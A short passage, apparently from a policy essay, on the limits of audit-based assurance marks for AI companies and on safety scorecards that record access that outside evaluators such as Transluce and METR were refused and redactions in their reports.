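The extra mark has drawbacks. Some readers would mistake a high assurance level for a high level of safety, although a thorough audit can also show that a company is careless. Deep audits are also expensive, so the richest companies would find it easiest to earn the top levels. And inspection doesn't guarantee informative grades. New York's hygiene inspectors can inspect any kitchen in the city, yet their scores still predicted little. Auditors would need the same checks on their consistency as the index's reviewers do.

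Scorecards could use some of the new evidence without waiting for full audits. Transluce will publish what access it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. METR can disclose when redactions hide something important. An indicator that recorded refusals and redactions would rely on an outsider's account instead of the company's. But raters would have to consider how much access each evaluator asked for, because a company could get full marks by choosing an evaluator that asked for little.
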